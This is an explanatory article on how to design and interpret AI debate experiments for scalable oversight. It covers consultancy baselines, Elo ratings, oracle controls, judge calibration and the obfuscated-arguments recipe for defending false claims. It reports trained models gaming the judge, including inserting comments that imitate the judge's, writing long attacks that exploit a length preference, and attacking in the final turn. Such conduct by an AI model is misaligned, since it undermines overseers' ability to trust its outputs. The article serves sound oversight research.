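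Weak evidence in the debates and weak deception in the consultancies would together be enough to erase a 10-point advantage, but it is less certain that they did so here. The 2-point difference between GPT-4's two conditions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so GPT-4 debate might have the same 10-point benefit as human debate, and the study might have missed it by chance. The conditions also didn't run in parallel. The researchers introduced consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, after many of the human debates had taken place, and the group of participants changed over those months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the study as finding debate effective with strong human debaters and ineffective with GPT-4. The claim about GPT-4 is stronger than the data support. The study does establish that, in its setup, GPT-4 quoted too little and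 deceived too poorly for its null result to be strong evidence against debate.

### What the wrong verdicts reveal

Michael and colleagues also read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often giving one session several labels. The 46% figure for evidence missed by the honest side comes from these labels. In 21% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater hadn't responded to the opponent, and in 8% the honest debater had said something false and been caught. The most common problem in the mistaken consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

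The researchers concluded from this that debate's advantage should grow as experts become more skilled, because skilled experts should make fewer of the mistakes that spoil debates and be better at the concealment that spoils consultancies. The researchers' comparison of humans with GPT-4 fits that prediction, although the changes in accuracy are too small to confirm it.

However, the 46% represents only about 11 debates, since judges got about 24 of the 154 wrong. The researchers also labelled only the debates that judges got wrong. Honest debaters may leave out important evidence just as often when they win. To learn whether omissions cause wrong verdicts, an experimenter has to label a sample of debates with correct verdicts too, preferably with raters who don't know the verdict.

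In a similar analysis of debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo, Khan and colleagues found that 67% of the human judges' mistakes involved poor use of evidence by the honest side, often because it overlooked a quotation that would have settled the question. Debate still beat consultancy in that experiment, so poor use of evidence doesn't necessarily produce a null result, but it probably makes the measured benefit smaller than better debaters could achieve.

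### Win rates and Elo ratings

An experimenter can measure how well debaters argue by having them debate each other and counting wins, rather than by grading their arguments. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran every match twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and averaged the results. They also showed the judge each transcript in both orders, because model judges tend to favour an answer in a particular position.

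A win rate means little without knowing the opponent. Elo ratings, which come from chess, solve this by giving every player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If one debater's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An Elo rating lead of 0 points predicts a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

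Khan and colleagues needed debaters of clearly different strength, and used ratings to check that they had them. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some wrote a single argument. Others wrote up to 32 versions and let another model choose the most persuasive, or revised their argument after reading a critique. Each debater debated four opponents of similar standing, on 291 questions per match. They then found the ratings that best fitted all the win rates, with the plain version of Claude 2.1 set at zero.

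The ratings confirmed that the debaters varied widely in skill. Averaged over three model judges, a GPT-4 Turbo debater that chose among 16 versions had a rating of 141, and a GPT-3.5 debater that did the same had a rating of −60. The rating formula predicts that the first would win 76% of debates between them.

Next, the researchers had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a different set of questions, and the judge's accuracy rose with the debater's rating. Testing debaters of different skill is much more informative than testing only one. If accuracy rises with skill, a null result with the weakest debaters probably reflects poor arguing, but if accuracy stays flat across a wide range of skill, something else is more likely to be the cause.

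A debater's Elo rating doesn't use the correct answers, which makes it harder to inflate. A debater that concedes whenever it has the wrong side raises the judge's accuracy but loses half its debates, so its rating falls. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for Elo rating instead of the judge's accuracy. Researchers who train debaters by self-play also optimize for win rate, as Arnesen and colleagues did in 2024.

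### When winning isn't the same as arguing well

An Elo rating measures a debater's success with a particular judge. In one of Khan and colleagues' matches, a GPT-3.5 debater won 18% of the time against a GPT-4 Turbo debater when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. When GPT-3.5 judged the same debates, the GPT-3.5 debater won 30% of the time. These win rates correspond to gaps of about 260 and 145 rating points, so the measured difference in skill was much smaller with the weaker judge.

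Human judges again differed from the models. The researchers collected 519 human judgments of sessions with two lower-rated debaters, the GPT-3.5 debater (rated −60) and a Claude 2.1 debater (rated 79). Both were less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo as consultants, and judges were less accurate after their debates than after GPT-4 Turbo's, so the broad ranking was right. But the two did about equally well with humans, despite the 139-point difference in their ratings. Experimenters who plan to use human judges should therefore confirm at least the top and bottom of the ranking with humans.

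Debaters can also win for reasons unrelated to skill. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, a model judge rated the longer arguments higher, so the researchers set a target of 100 words and filtered out arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that a model judge favoured whichever debater spoke second when the two took turns. Their judge also tended to pick the same side of a question regardless of who defended it, so most of its verdicts are weak evidence of the debaters' skill. It did this about 85% of the time in debates where both sides wrote simultaneously.

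The same experiment shows that two reasonable measures of skill can give opposite results. Carro and colleagues asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them argue both for and against those views. The models won more often when they argued for their stated views. But another model, which compared individual arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the writer believed, judged the arguments against the writer's view to be clearer and more relevant. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show which measure better predicts a judge's accuracy.

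The choice of measure in an oversight experiment should depend on the expert's role. The dishonest side's job is to persuade, and its win rate measures that directly. The honest side has to persuade by bringing out evidence, so the experiment should also measure how well it does that. Otherwise a debater that has learned to exploit the judge will look skilled. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that, in training, a critic without constraints tends to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

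Some measures of evidence are easy to compute. Khan and colleagues used a program that checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated themselves or made quotations up. If a debater's win rate rises while its number of genuine, new quotations falls, someone should read the transcripts before calling the change an improvement.

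## Checking that the honest side wins when it is given the evidence or the answer

Ratings and quotation counts can show that the experts argued badly, but they can't show how the judges would have done with better experts. An oracle control gives a better idea of this because the experimenter supplies what a better expert would have found.

### Where the help enters

In the ship example, the decisive evidence is the line about the spare pumps. Suppose an experiment on many questions like this one finds almost no benefit from debate. The experimenter then adds two conditions with the same questions and the same kind of judge. In one, the honest debater gets the decisive line before the debate starts. In the other, there is no debate, and the judge simply reads the line. The invented results are:

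| Condition | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% |
| Ordinary debate | 62% |
| Debate in which the honest side has the decisive line | 80% |
| Judge has the decisive line | 90% |

Giving the judge the evidence raises accuracy by 30 points, while ordinary debate raises it by only 2. Giving the honest debater the line adds another 18, so debaters mostly fail because they don't find it. The remaining 10 points are lost when the judge gets the line through a debater instead of directly. If the bottom row had been 62% instead, better debaters would not have helped, and the experimenter should look for confusing questions, a faulty answer key or judges who can't do the task.

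The help has to be the only difference between the conditions. A debater with an extra passage may win just because it writes more or sounds more confident. To rule this out, the experimenter can give the honest side an irrelevant passage of the same length in the ordinary debates. The judge shouldn't know which side got help. When the judge reads the evidence directly, the experimenter should mix it with other passages and leave it unlabelled, because a label such as "decisive" might give away the answer.

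Giving the honest debater the correct answer often helps little, because most debate experiments already assign it the correct side, so the answer only adds confidence. Telling it why the answer is correct, or where the opposing argument goes wrong, helps much more.

Giving the critic the correct answer adds information when the critic decides for itself whether to agree with a proposed solution, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, telling the critic the right verdict would help separate two possible causes of the null result, the critic's weak signal and the judge's failure to check claims. If the judges' scores then rose, the critic's weak signal was at least part of the problem. However, judges can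 also score well by copying a critic that is always right, so the experimenter would need to mix in critics that argue just as confidently for the wrong verdict.

The help can also enter at other points:

| Help | If accuracy rises | If accuracy doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees the decisive evidence | The judge, the task and the scoring can register a benefit | A null result reveals little about the protocol |
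| The judge can check facts on request | Judges had lacked a way to tell true claims from false ones | Judges ask about the wrong facts, misread the replies or get wrong replies |
| The honest debater gets the answer or the location of the error | Debaters weren't finding it themselves | The debater can't get the point across, or the judge can't use it |
| Training rewards the correct answer | The model can learn the task, and the score has room to rise | The training set-up probably couldn't show a benefit from any protocol |

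### Snippets helped judges, but arguments didn't

Parrish and colleagues' 2022 single-turn study included a condition much like the one in the top row, which makes its null result unusually informative.

Fourteen writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for assigned answers. Each question came with the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, which had either fooled hurried readers or been judged the best decoy by careful readers. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of the story, each up to 250 characters. Writers earned $0.10 for each judge they persuaded to choose a correct answer and $0.50 for each judge they persuaded to choose an incorrect one.

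The researchers recruited 194 judges online. Judges could study the question for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the full story and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. They rotated in random order through three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets for both answers, and the story with both the snippets and the arguments. No judge saw the same question twice, and three people judged each question in each condition.

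| Why the researchers chose the wrong answer | Story | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers and was the best decoy | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| It was the best decoy only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every group of questions, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. The released data cover 1,472 questions, so each condition had at least 4,400 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error on a difference between conditions would be about 2 points. The experiment could therefore have detected a benefit from arguments as large as the one from snippets.

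Snippets aren't a full oracle control, because writers on both sides picked them and the dishonest writers chose theirs to mislead. A cleaner control would show judges only the passage that settles the question, which would probably raise accuracy further. But the snippets show that judges could use evidence in 90 seconds and that their accuracy had room to improve.

These results don't show that judges read the arguments. Two 500-character arguments take roughly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, yet the median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without. Judges must have skipped or skimmed much of the text, or read the arguments and spent less time on something else. Of 91 judges surveyed afterwards, 51 reported using the arguments and 21 reported ignoring them out of mistrust. The two groups were about equally accurate. Judges who reported reading the snippets did significantly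 better than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful in general.

More time might not have changed this, because accuracy hardly varied in pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The small gains from extra time were clearest for judges who had only the story.

About a tenth of the tasks were catch trials. In the conditions with snippets, the researchers attached a snippet, an argument or both from a different question to the wrong answer, so an attentive judge would see that the material was unrelated to the answer. For judges with only the story, they used questions that a quick text search could answer. Among judges who completed at least five catch trials in a condition, the median accuracy was 88.9%.

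That figure makes general carelessness an unlikely explanation for the null result. Only 6.2% of judges were removed for carelessness, though the rule was fairly lenient, excluding people only if they scored below 60% after at least five catch trials. Someone guessing at random would get at least three of the first five right half the time, but would probably be removed after later trials.

Like the snippets, the catch trials don't show whether judges read the arguments. When the snippets are irrelevant too, a judge can pass without reading the argument. An experimenter could test this by keeping the snippets sound, mismatching only the argument, and reporting those trials separately.

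Parrish and colleagues wrote that their result might be specific to their set-up and wasn't strong evidence against debate in general. They suspected that the arguments failed because neither side replied to the other, although their two-turn follow-up also found no benefit. Their judges also couldn't question the writers. Michael and colleagues allowed questions in their own experiment and thought them likely to make debate more useful. The single-turn study does show that one unanswered argument per side didn't help hurried readers who already had snippets.

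### Fact-checking that made judges worse

Snippets give every judge the same evidence. An experimenter can instead let judges ask whether particular claims are true. This is closer to how a real overseer might work, but it can backfire.

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher used a language model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, read the description and debated each question three times. The judge never saw the description but could ask another copy of the model, which had read it, a fixed number of yes-or-no questions. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B model.

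| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-question figure, which comes from 39. The larger judge's drop in accuracy with one or two questions is too big to be chance. For the smaller judge, only the rise from 18.6% to 26.1% exceeds its margin of error, and it barely does.

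The researcher read the debates that judges got right without help and wrong with it. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest side, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, and trusted that side more after the fact-checker confirmed the claim.

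The first kind of mistake is a fault in the help, and an experimenter can catch it by checking a sample of replies by hand before the full experiment. Only the second kind counts against the judge. To find out whether judges ask about the wrong facts, the experimenter can add a condition in which someone who knows the answer picks the questions. If judges do well with those questions and badly with their own, they need help choosing what to check.

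The larger judge was also a poor choice for testing whether fact-checking helps. It was right in 98.1% of debates without any help, so its accuracy could rise by at most 1.9 points but fall by much more. Its perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that enough checking is better than none, since a judge with the original error rate would get all 39 debates right almost half the time.

### OpenAI's search for debates that honesty reliably wins

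The dishonest side in a debate has other tactics besides misusing a true fact. In late 2019, researchers at OpenAI set out to find which dishonest tactics work on judges and to design rules that defeat them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how their method changed during the work.

The researchers first planned a standard comparison in which many online workers would read debate transcripts. The workers' accuracy would be compared with that of two baseline groups, judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The researchers worried that the workers were rushing, but debate still didn't work reliably when they switched to very capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters for about an hour.

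They then replaced the baselines with a target. Judges had to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. If honest debaters have a systematic advantage, as the theory of debate predicts, they should win almost every time, so a small gain over a baseline would not be enough.

A high target also makes failure quick to detect. If judges get only 12 of the first 20 debates right, that practically rules out a true accuracy of 90%, whereas detecting a small gain over a baseline can take thousands of judgments. Demonstrating success takes longer, because even judges who make no mistakes must judge 29 debates to provide good evidence that their accuracy is above 90%. A high target also rejects protocols that help a lot but fall short of it, so it is more useful for improving a protocol than for measuring how much the protocol helps.

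Most of their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted questions that gave a clear gap between debaters and judges, and that the experimenters understood well enough to follow every move in the debate. They avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics or that one simple argument would settle, which would exclude the question about the ship.

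The researchers learned two other criteria from experience. They dropped a question about how slinkies behave because videos proved the answer but none of the debaters could explain it. Other questions had a reasonable case for a second answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest argument. Writing that argument before the experiment takes little effort and can reveal ambiguous questions.

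The ideal question was "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", which follows the same logic as a positive control. Debate could fail on a very hard question for many reasons, but few explanations remain if it fails when the debaters understand the physics, the judge is paying attention and there is clearly one right answer.

The researchers used such questions to find several problems, and changed the rules to address them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made each round focus on a single disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, for example by using "the iceberg" to mean the ice in one round and the ice plus its air bubble in another. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier round that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. Human experiments can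 only approximate this, for example with a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In one debate, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. The honest side knew this had to be wrong if no energy was lost, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine, but it couldn't say which step was mistaken. The researchers had no fix for this problem.

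Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and give a recipe for producing such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. It then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic. An honest debater who knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

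The dishonest debater can defend each of the two assertions the same way, with a new uncertain statement for each. After five rounds, the argument rests on 32 claims, of which 31 are true. An honest debater who challenges one at random has a 3% chance of finding the false one. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and the chance is 0.1%.

Honest arguments can be long too, so the judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long ones. For one physics question, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument and already had around 30 steps. A dishonest opponent can also claim that there must be a mistake somewhere in that argument.

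The evidence that people can do this in practice is weaker than the theory. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws, and the reply began "Not systematically". In a 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had come up with several such arguments and judged them by eye, but hadn't robustly shown the problem in an experiment.

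*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later defined the problem more exactly, as a case where a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which an honest debater can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent. However, the protocol accepts a true argument only if it is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on small uncertainties about its parts. Some problems may have no stable argument that a debater can find efficiently.

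### Giving the honest debater the flaw

When a judge accepts a long false argument, the honest debater may have failed to find the flaw, or the debater may have pointed it out and the judge didn't understand. An experimenter can separate these cases by telling the honest debater where the flaw is.

This requires arguments with known flaws. The person writing the dishonest argument can plant a false step and record its position. Another way is to build the problem backwards from its solution. Barnes and Christiano's illustration is a dishonest debater who claims that a huge number has no prime factors, because it has none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime but can't find its factors. An experimenter who made the number by multiplying two primes knows exactly what is wrong with the argument. (Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular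 trick would defeat debate, but it shows how the experimenter can know something that neither debater does.)

The experimenter then runs debates about each argument under three conditions. The honest debater gets no help in the first, learns only that the conclusion is false in the second, and learns which step is false in the third. Suppose judges score 55%, 56% and 90%. Telling the honest debater that the conclusion is false makes almost no difference, as one would expect if it already knew, but telling it which step is false raises the score by 34 points. The judge can recognise the flaw, but the honest debater can't find it without help. If all three scores were about 55%, the problem would be explaining the flaw to the judge.

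Some of the debates should be about sound arguments, with the dishonest side alleging a flaw in a specific step. Otherwise a judge could score well by rejecting every argument that someone attacks.

If the honest debater does much better when told where the flaw is, the argument may have been obfuscated, or the debater may not have been very good. Showing the argument to other experts, with plenty of time, would help distinguish the two. If most of them find the flaw within an hour, the experiment needed better debaters. If none of them do, the problem lies with the protocol, which relies on debaters to find flaws. Barnes likewise told Filan that the rules work by using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is, so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

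No published experiment appears to have given honest debaters a proof or the location of a known flaw and measured how much better they did than debaters without it. This is a serious gap because the obfuscated arguments problem is one of the main theoretical objections to debate, and the control that would isolate it is fairly easy to run.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closest to an oracle control. Researchers at Google DeepMind used correct answers to train a critic of mathematical solutions. The critic learned to label solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when it was rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing a weaker model judge of the true verdict. It could evidently tell right from wrong, so much of the difficulty was in persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may rarely have changed its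 verdicts, or that its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. But the critic had to learn from rewards which solutions were correct, whereas in an oracle control it would have been given the answer. And even when it could label a solution as wrong, it may not have been able to say where the mistake was.

### Rewarding the correct answer in training

In experiments that train models with debate, the oracle control can be a copy of the model trained with a reward for the correct answer and no judge. Its performance gives an approximate ceiling. Training on the verdicts of a judge who hears no critic gives the floor.

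The Google DeepMind experiment had both a floor and a ceiling. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6% when the judge read only the solution (the floor), 74.7% when it also read a critic's attack, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers (the ceiling). Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. The whole gap was 4.7 points, so an experiment with a few hundred test problems could easily have missed the gain from debate.

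Comparing the highest scores also understates what debate did. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell after peaking as the model learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's. The researchers could find each peak because they had the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so accuracy at the end of training is a fairer comparison for that situation.

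In mid-2026, another team ran a similar comparison with smaller models on competition mathematics. They expected training on correct answers to give the ceiling and consultancy, in which the model defends its solution with no critic, to give the floor. With a weak judge, two versions of debate fell between them, as the team had hoped. With a stronger judge, a copy of the model being trained, all four results were close together.

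The stronger judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly before training, so consultancy already gave nearly the same reward as the correct answers. If the team had used only that judge, they would have seen a null result for debate in an experiment where debate had almost no room to help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* makes the related criticism that the model had largely mastered the problems before training.

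Even the ordering with the weak judge is tentative. The team reported one run of each protocol from a single random seed, and repeated runs of the same training can differ by chance. They also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. They estimated that each run cost about $250, so three runs of each of the four protocols would have cost about $3,000.

Their transcripts showed that the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it was wrong. In the longer version of debate, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving, so their accuracy didn't reveal the problem. This is possible because the training method compared several attempts at the same problem, so a correct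 attempt could still get a higher reward than a wrong one even when the judge rejected most attempts of both kinds.

An experimenter who scored only the solutions would conclude that this debate training had worked. Comparing the results with the ceiling wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because training on correct answers involves no judge. Experimenters also need to score the judge's verdicts throughout training, counting its errors on correct and incorrect solutions separately.

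## Checking that judges understand the rules and use what they are shown

Suppose an honest debater quotes the line about the spare pumps, and the judge still decides that the engineer didn't know about the leak. The judge may have been skimming by then, may not have understood the quotation, or may have misunderstood the rules and assumed that neither debater would try to mislead. Or the judge may have followed everything and sided with the debater who sounded more confident. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to test attention, reading ability, understanding of the rules and use of the arguments separately.

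| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Catch trials; time spent on each page | Easy questions whose answers appear early, midway or late in a long transcript; share of verdicts in a usable format |
| Reading ability | Questions about a passage, with no debate | The same questions, with the passage inside a text as long as a real transcript |
| Understanding of the rules | A short quiz | The same quiz; a changed rule that should change the verdicts |
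| Use of the arguments | Opinions before and after the debate; verdicts from other judges on an edited transcript | A second verdict from the same model on an edited transcript |

Catch trials, like those in Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, mostly test attention. To test reading comprehension, the experimenter can show the judge the line about the pumps and ask what the engineer ordered and when. A judge who can't answer won't benefit from a debate that depends on that line.

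Model judges can give verdicts that the experimenter's software can't read, which can look like inattention in the results. When Elasky and colleagues shortened the instructions for one of their model judges, the share of debate verdicts that their software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. An experimenter who counts unreadable verdicts as wrong will underestimate the protocol for a reason unrelated to the arguments.

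To test whether judges use the arguments, experimenters have to change them. If deleting the decisive quotation leaves the verdicts as they were, the judge wasn't relying on it. If padding one side's speech with irrelevant text changes the verdicts, the judge is responding to length. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic soon dominated by writing long attacks that exploited the judge's preference for long text.

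Before blaming the judge for a wrong verdict, the experimenter should check that the transcript included the key evidence, because dishonest consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment often withheld it.

### Three questions about the rules

Debate has rules that people don't meet in ordinary conversation. A short quiz can reveal whether a judge has understood them:

1. *Each debater has to defend the answer that the experimenter assigned. Which of these is true?*
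   (a) Both debaters believe what they argue.
   (b) One debater is defending a wrong answer and may try to mislead you.
   (c) Both debaters may be defending wrong answers.
2. *A debater concedes that the captain praised the hull, but argues that the praise came before the inspection. What follows?*
   (a) That debater has lost.
   (b) The captain never praised the hull.
   (c) You can take it that the captain praised the hull, but you still have to decide whether it matters.
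3. *You gain 1 point for a correct verdict, lose 3 points for a wrong one and get nothing if you abstain. You think the first answer is 65% likely to be right. What should you do?*
   (a) Abstain.
   (b) Choose the first answer.
   (c) Choose the second answer.

The correct answers are b, c and a. In the third question, choosing the first answer would lose 0.4 points on average (0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4), and choosing is worthwhile only if the judge is more than 75% confident. Without a question like this, an experimenter can't tell whether judges who rarely abstain are confident or have misread the payments. If judges can pay for another round instead of abstaining, the question should cover when that is worth the cost.

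The quiz has to match the protocol. For example, option (c) in the first question would be correct in a debate where both experts choose their own answers, since both might choose wrong ones.

Passing the quiz is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person, because a model may state a rule correctly and then not apply it. Changing the rule is a better test. The experimenter can tell the judge in one condition that the consultant argues for the right answer 50% of the time, and in another that the figure is 90%. A judge who applies the rule will agree with the consultant more often in the second condition. If the agreement rate is the same in both, the judge isn't using the information.

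### Judges who believe whoever speaks

Some judges agree with almost anyone who argues a case to them, which makes consultancy a very easy baseline to beat. If the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, a judge who always agrees scores exactly 50%. A judge who agrees 90% of the time can score at most 60%, because even if they agree with every correct consultant, they must also accept 80% of the wrong answers. In a debate, the same judge hears both sides and can't agree with both.

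Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports this only for the strongest consultants, with whom the judge agreed over 90% of the time. Either way, part of debate's advantage in those comparisons probably came from the judge's tendency to believe a single speaker.

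Arnesen and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in GPT-4 Turbo, which sided with the consultant 72% of the time before they had trained any consultants to persuade it. It also gave overconfident probabilities. They wanted a judge that starts from even odds that a consultant is right, and that is calibrated, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

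The researchers trained a new judge by fine-tuning GPT-4 Turbo on human judgments of 851 debates and 760 consultancies from experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The model learned to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, although roughly 10% of the human verdicts may have been wrong. Instead of the confidence the model wrote down, the researchers used the probability it assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated. On transcripts held back from training, the new judge was more accurate and better calibrated for both protocols.

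The researchers used this judge to test debaters based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model that they had trained to win debates against itself. The judge couldn't see the stories that the 433 questions were about. They also added two versions of consultancy to find out what the judge was getting from debate:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
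| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, each written without sight of the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches, including replies to each other | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but replies can account for only about 2 of them. The rest came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Debates with one round, which left no chance to reply, also gave the same accuracy as debates with two. Either the debaters didn't write useful replies or the judge didn't use them, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. An experimenter could find out by inserting replies from someone who has read the story and knows exactly where the other side went wrong.

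Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether their models had learned to persuade in general or only to exploit this judge. They showed the transcripts to GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained as a judge. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge. Running a second judge on the same transcripts takes little effort and would be a useful check in almost any experiment with model judges.

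A judge's calibration may not carry over to new experts. The calibrated judge sided with the final version of the consultant about 50% of the time but with the earliest version only 36% of the time, possibly because it had learned from transcripts of stronger speakers. Researchers therefore need to measure the agreement rate again for each new expert. They also need to report it separately for cases where the expert was right and cases where the expert was wrong, because a judge who tosses a coin would also agree 50% of the time.

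### What screening leaves untested

Human judges can be just as trusting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one. They scored 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

To choose these judges, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and shortlisted 158 whose answers were clear and consistent, while keeping a demographic balance. Further filters for completion time and thoroughness left 68, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptical of vaccines and masks. Judges read guidelines before each session and had to write at least 50 characters after each of its three rounds. The researchers then discarded incomplete or unusually quick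 sessions.

This probably removed most people who were rushing, and the writing requirement made it hard to click through without reading anything. But the descriptions of recruitment and the interface mention no catch trials or quiz on the rules. The most important rule was that the consultant argued for a wrong answer half the time. A judge who didn't know this might reasonably have treated the consultant as an ordinary helpful assistant.

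The published results give a rough idea of how far judges trusted the consultant. Judges ended on its side in about 73% of sessions (84% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong). Some of that agreement didn't come from persuasion, because the consultant defended the judge's own first opinion in half the sessions. When it opposed that opinion, judges switched to its side 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges switched in 60% of these sessions.

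Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but they still accepted many bad ones. If they knew that the consultant's side was random, these mistakes reflect the weakness that consultancy is meant to expose. If they didn't, clearer instructions might have prevented many of the mistakes and reduced debate's 10-point advantage. A single quiz question would have shown whether they knew. The same problem applies to the study's model judges, who were told in the published instructions to be critical but not that the consultant is wrong half the time.

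The screening also differed between the two protocols. All 68 judges took part in consultancy, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for debate based on how thoughtfully they had engaged and how well they had explained their reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and had more practice. They weren't much better informed, since accuracy before seeing the AI's arguments was 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions. But that accuracy doesn't measure how judges handle arguments, which was the basis for selecting them. Comparing the debate sessions with the same 51 judges' consultancy sessions would remove the difference in selection, though not the difference in practice.

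### A null result blamed first on the judges and then on the answer key

Judges who understand the rules may still make poor use of the arguments. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako thought they had found a clear case of this. In their experiment, stronger models wrote solutions to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Weaker models from the same families judged the solutions. Each debater defended its own solution, and the judge could rule both solutions right or both wrong.

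The researchers compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which varied the tasks, the model family, the number of proposed solutions, and whether debaters gave their first speech or the best of four. Debate did worse in 11, tied in 4 and did better in only 1. They also ran a condition with no speeches, where the judge saw only the proposed solutions. Judges did as well or better without speeches in nearly every comparison, so the speeches weren't helping them.

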